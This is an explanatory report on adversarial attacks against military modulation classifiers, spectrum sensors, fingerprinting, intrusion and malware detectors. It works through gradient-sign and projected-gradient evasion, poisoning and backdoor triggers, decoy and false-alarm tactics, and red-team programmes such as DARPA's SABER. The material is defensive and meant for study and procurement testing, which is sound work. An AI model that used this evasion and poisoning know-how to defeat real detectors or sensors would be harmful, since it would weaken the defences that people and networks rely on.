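# Adversarial manipulation of learned classifiers in military communications and network defence

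## What the classifiers do and how small changes to their input fool them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a system learns from data, and of defences against them. In military communications and network defence, the usual target is a classifier, a learned model that assigns an input, such as a stretch of radio signal or a network connection, to one of several classes. An opponent who controls part of the input can alter it so that the classifier mislabels it but it still serves the sender's aim. For example, a mislabelled radio message can still reach its intended receiver, and mislabelled malware can still run. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change made to the original is called the perturbation.

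Research on adversarial manipulation of classifiers is older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups of researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters. In 2013 two other groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently showed how to use gradients to find such examples efficiently. Most of the early adversarial work on neural networks concerned images, and work on radio signals came later. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) still described research on wireless systems as at an early stage.

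### Five uses

To send data by radio, a transmitter varies the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave according to a fixed scheme called the modulation. QPSK, for example, moves the phase among four positions, so each symbol carries two bits; 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase, so each symbol carries four. Modulation classification identifies the scheme from the received signal. The input is usually a run of I/Q samples, the pairs of numbers in which a digital receiver records a signal's amplitude and phase, and the output is one label from a fixed list. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the task as a choice among K hypotheses, one per scheme. The task is hard because noise, fading, and unknown offsets in timing, frequency and phase also affect the samples. Older methods calculate the probability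 of the samples under each hypothesis, which is optimal in theory but often intractable in practice; neural networks instead learn the mapping from labelled recordings. A demodulator, a spectrum manager looking for a source of interference, or an electronic-warfare or signals-intelligence system may act on the result. A receiver that mistakes QPSK for 16-QAM will try to extract four bits from each symbol that carries two.

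Spectrum sensing is the simpler task of detecting whether anyone is transmitting in a band. The classifier takes I/Q samples, or measurements of power across time and frequency, and returns "busy" or "idle". A radio that shares the band then waits or transmits accordingly. Both errors are useful to an opponent, since a false "busy" stops the radio from transmitting and a false "idle" makes it transmit over somebody else's signal.

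Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small hardware imperfections visible in its signal. The input is again I/Q samples, and the output is the identity of a known device or "unknown". An access-control system may use the result to admit or refuse the device, and an analyst may use it to track a transmitter from place to place. Adesina and colleagues list several kinds of neural network that researchers have tried for this task, including networks designed for sequences.

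An intrusion detector labels network traffic as benign or as part of an attack. Its input is typically a connection record, a row of numbers such as the duration, the bytes sent each way and the count of recent connections to the same machine. When it flags a connection, it alerts an analyst or a firewall blocks the connection automatically. A detector's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. Because nearly all traffic is benign, the false alarm rate has to be tiny. On a network with a million benign connections a day, a rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alerts. Raising the alert threshold reduces that number but also makes it easier for an attacker to stay below the threshold.

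Malware detectors label files "malicious" or "benign", usually with a score, and security software quarantines the file or lets it run. Some detectors take the raw bytes, and others take a list of features computed from the file, such as the system functions it calls. The distinction between feature space (the numbers a classifier reads) and problem space (the real traffic, files or signals from which software computes those numbers) matters for all later testing. Changing a number in feature space is easy, but an attacker needs a real file that produces the changed number and still works as malware.

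### From the loss to an attack

All five kinds of classifier can be neural classifiers. A neural classifier is a function that takes n input numbers, written together as x, and returns a score for each class. It computes the scores in layers, each a set of weighted sums followed by a simple non-linear step. Training adjusts the weights, written θ. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

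Training needs a measure of error, the loss J(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y. If that probability is 1, the loss is zero, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training changes θ a little at a time to reduce the average loss over many labelled inputs. To determine the direction of each change, the training software computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The same calculation, backpropagation, also gives the gradient with respect to the input, the rates at which the loss changes as each entry of x changes. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x instead.

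The adversarial example then becomes an optimisation problem. Find the smallest perturbation r for which the label changes:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size, and the modeller chooses which norm to use. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is the natural measure for a radio signal, because its square is the perturbation's energy. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry and is commonly used for pictures. Neither norm is a good guide to whether a file still runs after its bytes are changed. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Szegedy's group used the ℓ2 norm and looked for a change that would make the classifier assign the input to a particular chosen class.

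Solving this exactly for a large network is rarely feasible, so most attacks turn the problem round. They fix a budget ε for the size of r and look for the r within it that raises the loss most. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small r, the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g · r

Here g · r is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching change. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library for robustness tests, gives this linearisation as the intuition behind the one-step attack. Once the loss is linear the best perturbation follows at once. If the limit is on each entry separately (ℓ∞), every entry should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

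r = ε sign(g)

The linearised loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and named it the fast gradient sign method. If the limit is on total energy (ℓ2), the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

r = ε g / ‖g‖₂

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this variant the "Fast Gradient L2" method. It is the fairer comparison for radio because it fixes how much power the attacker uses. Either version takes one gradient calculation, about as much computation as one training step on a single input.

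A one-step attack relies on the straight-line approximation of the loss staying accurate all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking a series of short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Whenever the accumulated perturbation exceeds the budget, the attacker projects it back, replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. For ℓ2 this means shrinking r to length ε, and for ℓ∞ it means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Because the repeated attack follows the curve of the loss, it usually finds errors that a single step misses.

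When one of these searches fools the classifier with a perturbation of a given size, it proves that the smallest perturbation that works is no larger. A failed search doesn't establish a minimum size, because a better search might have succeeded. Only a mathematical proof can do that, by establishing a certified radius, which is a perturbation size below which the classifier's answer cannot change.

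### A worked example with 256 inputs

A very simple classifier shows where the attacker's advantage comes from. Suppose it adds up 256 numbers, as many as 128 I/Q pairs contain, giving each a weight of 1. It returns one label if the sum is above a threshold and another otherwise. Suppose too that the signal's entries have a root-mean-square value of 1 and that their sum is 12.8 above the threshold. That is an ordinary margin, since a sum of 256 such entries with random signs is typically about 16 in size.

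Now the attacker subtracts 0.05 from every entry. Each change is a twentieth of the signal's typical value, but together the 256 changes lower the sum by 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, to the threshold. Subtracting slightly more from each entry flips the label.

Random noise of the same power moves the score much less. If each entry changes independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, most of the effects on the score cancel. The standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of entries, giving 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score 16 times as far as typical noise. To match it, the noise would need a standard deviation 16 times as large, or 0.8 per entry. Because power is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, this requires 256 times the power.

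Radio engineers express such ratios in decibels, ten times the base-ten logarithm of a ratio of powers, so 256 is about 24 dB. The literature often uses the ratios of signal to noise (SNR), perturbation to signal (PSR) and perturbation to noise (PNR). In the example, the aligned perturbation has a PSR of −26 dB. Noise would have to be nearly as strong as the signal, at about −2 dB relative to it, to typically move the score as far. With an SNR of 10 dB, the aligned perturbation has a PNR of −16 dB, which means it has a fortieth of the power of the noise already in the receiver. It still moves the score two and a half times as far as that noise typically does.

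Even the 24 dB figure overstates how effective noise is. Noise has no preferred direction, so at that power it pushes the score past the threshold in only about one case in six. Increasing the power further helps less and less, and on this linear score no amount of noise flips the label more than half the time.

The result also holds when the weights are unequal. For any linear score over n inputs, a perturbation proportional to the weights moves the score √n times as far as typical noise of the same energy. The sign method moves the score as far only when the weights are equal in size, and it does less well when a few of them dominate. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) quotes Goodfellow and colleagues on the underlying point, which is that the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation (the largest change to any one input) does not grow with the number of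 inputs, while the effect on the output can grow in proportion to that number.

This is why a crafted signal can beat plain jamming. A jammer ignores the classifier's weights and degrades the link for everyone. An attacker who knows the weights can use a small fraction of the power and may leave the message readable for its intended receiver. Adesina and colleagues also stress that adversarial perturbations are not white noise, and give the example of a small perturbation that makes a classifier mistake QPSK for 16-QAM. But the advantage depends entirely on aligning the changes with the weights. If each of the 256 changes arrived with a random sign, the perturbation would have no more effect than noise, and if every sign were reversed, it would push the score in the wrong direction. A radio channel delays signals and rotates their phase, so an advantage calculated on a computer may be lost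 by the time the signal reaches the receiver.

Real networks are only locally linear. The gradient changes as the input moves, so the factor of √n helps explain the mechanism but does not predict how any fielded model will behave. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are nonetheless "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and their one-step attack fooled an image classifier on 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Later image results show the limits of the linear approximation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports an error rate of roughly 63 to 69% under the one-step attack for budgets from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear, increasing the budget sixteenfold would have increased the rise in loss sixteenfold, and one would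 expect far more errors. A tester who tries only the one-step attack can therefore overestimate the classifier's robustness.

Linearity may not be the whole cause. According to the 2016 paper on boundary tilting, the linear explanation was generally accepted at the time. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but don't match what a person perceives. Both explanations can be true, and the tests are the same under either.

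### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the model's weights and the input, and can choose any perturbation. Real opponents have less knowledge and control, so a claim that a classifier "resists attack" means little without a description of the attacker. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides terms for that description. It sorts attacks on predictive models, including these classifiers, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

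Evasion attacks manipulate the inputs to a classifier already in use, while poisoning attacks manipulate the data from which it learns. Everything derived above is evasion. An intrusion detector retrained weekly on recent traffic is vulnerable to poisoning because an opponent can supply some of that traffic. In a backdoor attack, which combines both methods, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, then adds the same pattern to a later input to trigger an error.

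The taxonomy distinguishes three attacker goals: disrupting a service (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity) and extracting information from it (privacy). Evasion is an attack on integrity. It can be targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label, or untargeted, where any wrong label will do. The two differ only when there are more than two classes, and the difference can then determine whether an attack achieves its purpose. For example, a transmitter hiding from a fingerprinting system need only look like something else, but one trying to get past access control must look like a particular authorised device. In the formulas above, a targeted attacker replaces y with the chosen label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

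Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, weights and training data. Few real opponents know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a worst case for testing. Their definition also includes the adaptive attack, a test attack designed with full knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can ask the developers for the weights. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most see the classifier's answers to queries. If those answers include confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If they are only labels, the attacker can still trace the boundary between classes through repeated queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers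 fall between these extremes. They may know the architecture but not the weights, for example, or know which features an intrusion detector computes.

Query counts of that kind come mostly from online services that return an answer to anybody who asks. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker can neither write directly to a radio classifier's input nor read its output, and has to infer the result from what the radio does next. A network attacker is somewhat better placed, because a blocked connection reveals the classifier's decision.

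An attacker who cannot query the target can still exploit transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box attack against it, and sends the result to the real target. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) connects transferability with the linear argument. It says that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along the gradient direction, rather than the fine, isolated pockets researchers had earlier pictured, and that broad regions in two models are more likely to overlap. According to Vassilev and colleagues, how well an attack transfers depends on the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. How much harder needs to be measured for each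 system, with a substitute trained on data the opponent could plausibly collect.

An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every input can use a universal perturbation, which is a single fixed perturbation that fools a classifier on many different inputs. Researchers first built these for images and found that perturbations made for one network architecture also fooled others. They are useful against radio classifiers because the attacker can prepare the waveform in advance without knowing what the sender will transmit.

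Opponents in the field do not necessarily compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. A test programme needs to include simple manipulations like these as well as the mathematical worst case.

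NIST is revising the taxonomy. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft successor with the same title, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, and it is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which use a model to take actions, and has added a separate index of such attacks. The 2025 edition had only one short section on agents. According to its abstract, the draft keeps the hierarchy of methods, life-cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a requirement built on those dimensions should carry over.

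The most visible difference is that NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the earlier edition had "AI". It changed the term because an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces "AI" across federal agencies. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new label does not indicate how capable a system is, and a contract written this winter will probably have to mention both terms. Until NIST finalises the draft, the edition to cite is NIST AI 100-2e2025, from March 2025.

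## Deciding how much protection a classifier needs

Protecting a classifier takes money and testing time, and some defences make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. How much protection a classifier needs depends on what an opponent would gain by fooling it and whether the opponent has an easier way to get the same thing. Specialists disagree about how much military systems need, and there is little field evidence to settle the question.

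### What each error costs

The harm an error causes depends on what people or software do with the label. If a receiver that listens for hostile transmitters misses an air-defence radar, planners may send aircraft within range of the missiles. If it labels a friendly radio as hostile, somebody may jam that radio or fire on the unit using it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on software that advises commanders, lists misidentified targets, collateral damage and unintended escalation among the possible results of such failures, "even where a human remains formally in control".

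On a network, a missed intrusion gives the intruder time to copy files or spread to other machines, so the cost grows until somebody notices. One false alarm costs an analyst a few minutes. If software blocks flagged connections automatically, it also cuts off a legitimate user. An operator can write the two costs in one line:

daily cost = M (1 − d) c₁ + B f c₂

Here M and B are the numbers of malicious and benign connections in a day, d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, c₁ is the average cost of a miss, and c₂ is the average cost of a false alarm. An opponent can increase either term by evading detection, which lowers d, or by sending harmless traffic that resembles an attack, which adds false alarms.

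### Ten million connections a day

Suppose a network carries 10 million connections a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real, even though it labels 99.9% of all connections correctly.

If an opponent now finds a manipulation that halves the detection rate, the detector misses about 50 malicious connections a day instead of one. But the total number of alarms falls only from about 10,099 to about 10,049, or half a percent. Even if the network's traffic never changed, chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An operator who knew the normal average exactly would need some 37 days of counts before a drop of 50 a day reached three standard deviations. Real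 traffic varies far more than that, so in practice nobody would notice the drop.

Sending known malicious test connections through the detector each day is a better check. It shows when the detector has stopped working, but it misses an evasion that works only on traffic the opponent has altered, because the detector still flags the unaltered test connections.

Raising the false alarm rate to 1%, unlike halving the detection rate, is obvious to everybody, because the detector now produces about 100,000 alarms a day. At five minutes each, even the original 10,000 would fill about 104 eight-hour shifts, so a real team already examines only some of them. If it examines 1,000 chosen at random, about ten are real before the attack, about five when the detection rate is halved, and only about one when there are 100,000 alarms. The extra false alarms therefore help the intruder more than evasion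 does, without lowering the detection rate. An opponent can cause them by adding only about 90,000 connections that trigger the detector, less than 1% of the day's traffic. A team that ranks its alarms well will do better than this, provided that the opponent's decoys don't rank high too.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, describe the same tactic on the battlefield. Decoys produce false detections that people have to spend time checking, and eventually the defender may have to ignore the AI system altogether. They also point out that the tactic has a drawback for the attacker, because every decoy the defender recognises becomes a training example.

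### Quiet errors and jamming

A fooled classifier returns an ordinary-looking label, so the attack can be harder to notice than jamming. Operators usually notice jamming within seconds and can change frequency or look for the jammer. Zhang and colleagues describe the time needed to discover an attack on a classifier as "highly variable", since it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the system's output. Missed detections are the hardest to discover, because the analyst never sees the input the system passed over. *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, from The Cipher Brief, makes the same point about intelligence analysis, where a manipulated system might overlook a pattern that nobody else is looking for.

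The opponent's benefit is roughly the harm done per day multiplied by the number of days before discovery. In the network example, a fault that stopped the detector from catching anything but was discovered within an hour would hide about four malicious connections. The fault that only halved its detection rate would hide about 1,800 because it went unnoticed for 37 days.

However, if the defender's behaviour doesn't change, the opponent may not know whether a quiet attack has worked. A commander can see that a jammed radio has gone silent, but would have to trust that a hidden launcher has fooled a distant classifier. Some opponents will therefore prefer a cruder but more dependable attack, such as jamming. Quiet manipulation suits an opponent who can observe the result, or who loses little if it fails.

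### The military case for concern

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme on this problem called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme aims to build a model red team that can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. DARPA accepts that researchers have shown since 2014 how to manipulate AI through its input, but typically in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. The US military also has little ability to test the AI systems it has already deployed. DARPA therefore concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". A buyer should not take this as a claim that the risks are high.

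In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says the unexplored question is how an adversary could combine known weaknesses "to cause real harm on the battlefield". In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he adds that people have concentrated too much on the model and too little on everything around it. His programme briefing, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), marks eight points of attack. An opponent could alter the surroundings to poison future training data, manipulate a sensor, corrupt the sensor's feed or break into the database. They could also tamper with the model itself, degrade the data reaching it in use, probe it for information, or plant a trigger or visible pattern that causes errors in operation.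 Most of these attacks have an obvious counterpart in a radio receiver or a network monitor.

SABER tests the idea in two nine-month exercises, the first with an autonomous ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Each has experiments after one, three, six and nine months. Bastian scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, for example the ratio of a vehicle's average speeds. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to comparable units, and the weights θ add up to one. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5) at T = 0.3 and C = 0.1 has an R of 3.3. An attack that cuts the speed to a fifth (P = 0.2) but needs T = 0.9 and C = 0.7 has half that score. Including time and cost is sensible because an opponent has to spend both to produce the attack.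 Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, but on these definitions a cheaper, more damaging attack makes 1/R smaller, so lower values mean greater risk.

The exercises will also vary what the attacker knows, with four levels of access from white-box down to "hidden-box", according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). They will include experiments on how stealthy the attacks are. The programme sets no limit on computing resources but will measure them. It covers small classifiers and similar models, but not language models. Its teams will tell the developers what they find, but improving the defences is outside its scope.

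SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2026), in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results will cover vehicles that navigate mainly by cameras and similar sensors, so someone buying a modulation classifier or an intrusion detector can use SABER's method but will still need separate measurements.

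A second argument for concern, made by Bresnick and Probasco (2026) in *The Data Is the Target*, is that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data gives opponents an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy. They note that the US military uses its Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for the Israeli security institute INSS, calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability. Propaganda works only if people encounter it, whereas someone who relies on a poisoned system may see only the effects of the manipulated material.

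*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, urges the United States to poison adversaries' training data covertly. It also warns that Americans must expect the same against their own surveillance and targeting systems. The post is good evidence of motive, but not of how often such an operation would succeed, which depends on whether the opponent can get at the data.

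In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025. His unit did not know who held a particular trench. He knew Russian forces were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, leaving a bunker there to check, which revealed who held the trench.

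Maurin also describes Russian decoy drones fitted with a lens that gives them a radar signature close to an armed drone's. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 a missile, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded with a $2,500 interceptor drone, which can cost less than the decoy.

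These cases show that armies work hard to deceive sensors and the people behind them, often with cheap equipment, but none shows a learned classifier failing. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, saw a human reaction to the fake call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy, so a new one may work only for a short period.

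### The network operators' case

Network operators have more immediate cause for concern because strangers constantly send them inputs. The NIST taxonomy describes phishing pages on which attackers had already altered images to get past a commercial detector.

Automation increases the stakes. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, reports that the US Army wants software agents, under Project Griffin, to read its many network sensors and take defensive actions automatically. An Army official asked industry to help ensure that the agents don't "inadvertently increase our attack surface", and warned that the Army would be exposed if an adversary attacked vulnerable agents.

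The official's point about agents in general also applies to a classifier that triggers them. In the example above, automatic blocking would cut off about 10,000 legitimate connections a day. An opponent who could make friendly traffic look malicious could use that blocking to shut down parts of the network. Blocking also shows the opponent which connections the detector has flagged.

### RAND's case for doubt

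Zhang and colleagues found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies, because such attacks require a lot of knowledge, are hard to deliver, and often work less well than simpler methods. They imagined a defender using cameras, radar imagery and intercepted communications to search for a valuable object that an opponent was trying to hide, and tested attacks on each type of sensor.

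The first experiment measured how much secrecy protects a classifier. The team trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge. When the attacker lacked the weights, the team trained a substitute model, built the attack on it, and transferred the attack to the original classifier.

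| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the architecture or training data | 18% |
| The architecture | 15% |
| The training data | 16% |
| The architecture and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

Keeping everything secret raised the defender's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 18%. A classifier that accurate is still useless when random guessing gives 10%, so on these numbers secrecy is a poor substitute for robustness.

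The experiment may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures were so uniform that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only slightly, to 20%. They also let the attacker alter every pixel digitally, which few real opponents could do. They recommend that the US military repeat the measurement on its production models, and a buyer of a radio classifier should ask for the same.

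Two simple defences gave disappointing results. One split the training data to build three separate models, with two kept in reserve in case an opponent stole the first. Each model was weaker, and accuracy under the black-box attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. The other defence shuffled the pixels in a way the opponent couldn't copy. This made the attacks less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

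#### From the screen to the field

The sceptical argument rests mainly on physical tests. Zhang and colleagues designed printed patterns to hide a Jeep from three detection models, with full knowledge of each model. When the patterns were added digitally to images, they reduced detection to almost nothing. When they were attached to a real Jeep filmed from a drone, they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic distances.

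According to the study, even an attack with a 99% success rate would fail against video, because at 30 frames a second the model would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as acknowledged in a note in the study. That is doubtful, since successive frames look nearly alike and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. The same caution applies to a radio classifier that examines many stretches of one transmission, because repeated looks at the same manipulated signal are not independent chances to detect the manipulation.

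For radar imagery, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Reflectors placed on vehicles reduced the model's mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and identifying objects, from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56%. This is encouraging, but the retrained model was tested on the same kind of centred reflector it had learned from, and the opponent had no chance to respond. The defender also had to know about the reflectors before retraining.

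#### Crafted sound against plain static

The experiment on voice intercepts is the closest to signals work. A model identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese with 82% accuracy on average. A crafted perturbation lowered this to 70%. Making the recording quieter lowered it to 75%, adding static to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. An opponent who can add static or reduce the sampling rate therefore hardly needs gradients to craft a perturbation. According to the paper, reducing the sampling rate by just 10% does significant damage, and listeners don't notice the change.

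But the crafted attack was at a serious disadvantage, because Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed it to make transcription software write down the wrong words, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on a model that identifies speakers. They confirmed that it could reach a 100% success rate against transcription software, with about a minute of computing for each second of audio. The drop from 82% to 70% therefore measures how well an attack built for one task carries over to another. It doesn't show that crafted attacks are generally weaker than static.

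The crafted attack was also harder to detect. When the team plotted statistical features of the recordings, the quieter, slower and noisier versions formed clearly separate groups, but the crafted versions were much harder to tell from the originals. A defender who monitors for odd signals would therefore have a good chance of catching the more damaging manipulations and a worse chance of catching the crafted one.

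The attack failed over a small radio because both the crafted clips and the untouched originals arrived with too much static for the transcription software to work. Zhang and colleagues still thought that audio attacks might be approaching operational relevance. They cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, which only needs to query the target system and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, though these took place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

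#### How far the conclusion reaches

RAND's headline finding is narrower than it may seem. All the systems were notional stand-ins built from public data, and the study dealt only with concealment. It left out decoys and false alarms, which the network example suggests can be more useful to an attacker. It also left out attackers who get inside the network and alter the data digitally. The study covered intercepted speech but, partly to keep the work unclassified, did not test classifiers that identify emitters such as radars. It therefore doesn't show whether an opponent can disguise a radar pulse or a modulation scheme.

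When DARPA launched SABER, it agreed with the RAND study's main factual premise that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that premise but does not settle the study's conclusion. RAND's team tried some attacks, found them hard to deliver, and judged the risk modest. DARPA thinks the lack of demonstrations is partly because nobody had the tools and test ranges to attempt them. Deciding between these views requires field tests by a capable red team, and SABER has not yet reported any.

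### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A second group of sceptics argues from what attackers actually do. One example is *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world. Their evidence includes the hand-altered phishing pages already mentioned. If opponents behave this way, testing a classifier mainly against small optimised perturbations prepares defenders for the wrong attack.

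*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that rudimentary methods can trick many vision models, while gradient methods need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. It favours attacking the whole system with several techniques at once, because a weakness in the model may not be a weakness in the product.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that outsiders can neither see nor query an intrusion detector, which makes a white-box attack "highly unrealistic". They still use white-box attacks in their own tests, reasoning that a detector that withstands an attacker with every advantage should also withstand a weaker one.

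It is reassuring when a classifier passes a harsh test, but a failure does not prove that it is vulnerable in practice, because the test may allow changes that no real traffic could contain.

The evidence about real attackers also has a weakness, because the phishing pages came from a set that the detector had marked as uncertain. Any page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence would have been left out, however well crafted the attack. A search for optimised attacks in this set will therefore tend to find the clumsy ones. Skilful ones may not exist, but their absence from the sample is only weak evidence of that.

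An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find a small, effective change. Trial and error is enough if the attacker can see the results, and a substitute model sometimes works if they can't. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack that fooled a detector in actual use by changing a few bytes of a file. Like the sceptics, the paper criticises the use of hypothetical targets, and it recommends that researchers attack real systems and show specific harm.

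The claim that outsiders can't query an intrusion detector is also open to doubt. An opponent may be able to buy the same commercial product and study it in private. And if a detector blocks connections automatically, an attacker can learn which ones it flags by seeing which are blocked. In the network example, the attacker's failed attempts could easily go unread. The team examines 1,000 of about 10,100 alarms, so if the attacker sent 20 trial connections and the detector flagged them all, the team would expect to look at only about two, with nothing to mark them as part of a series.

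The sceptics are right to begin with crude manipulations, which take little effort and work. A classifier that fails against added static or a slightly altered sampling rate isn't ready for anything more demanding. But the case for ignoring crafted attacks altogether depends on opponents having little knowledge, little feedback and little reason to stay quiet. The buyer can check whether those conditions hold for a particular classifier.

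### Writing down the attacker

Zhang and colleagues recommend assessing the threat to each system by considering whether the opponent wants to interfere with it, what the opponent could plausibly do, what that would cost, and what countermeasures would cost the defender. The buyer can make these questions testable by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget in writing.

The buyer first identifies the decision that depends on the classifier's label, then describes what happens after each kind of error and how long the error could last before anyone noticed. The buyer can then define the attacker's goal as causing a specific wrong label, on a stated share of inputs, for a stated time, because a goal such as "degrade performance" is too vague to test.

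To assess what an opponent could know about the classifier, the buyer goes through the training data, architecture, weights, input features and defences one at a time, and records how an opponent might obtain each. If the buyer lists an item as secret, the record should explain why. If the opponent could capture the equipment or buy a copy, the buyer should assume the opponent knows the weights.

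Access covers which parts of the input the opponent can change, where in the chain it can change them, and what it can observe afterwards. Bastian's eight points of attack are a useful checklist for this. The budget limits the size of the change, the number of attempts, time and money. It also includes what has to keep working, such as the opponent's own radio link.

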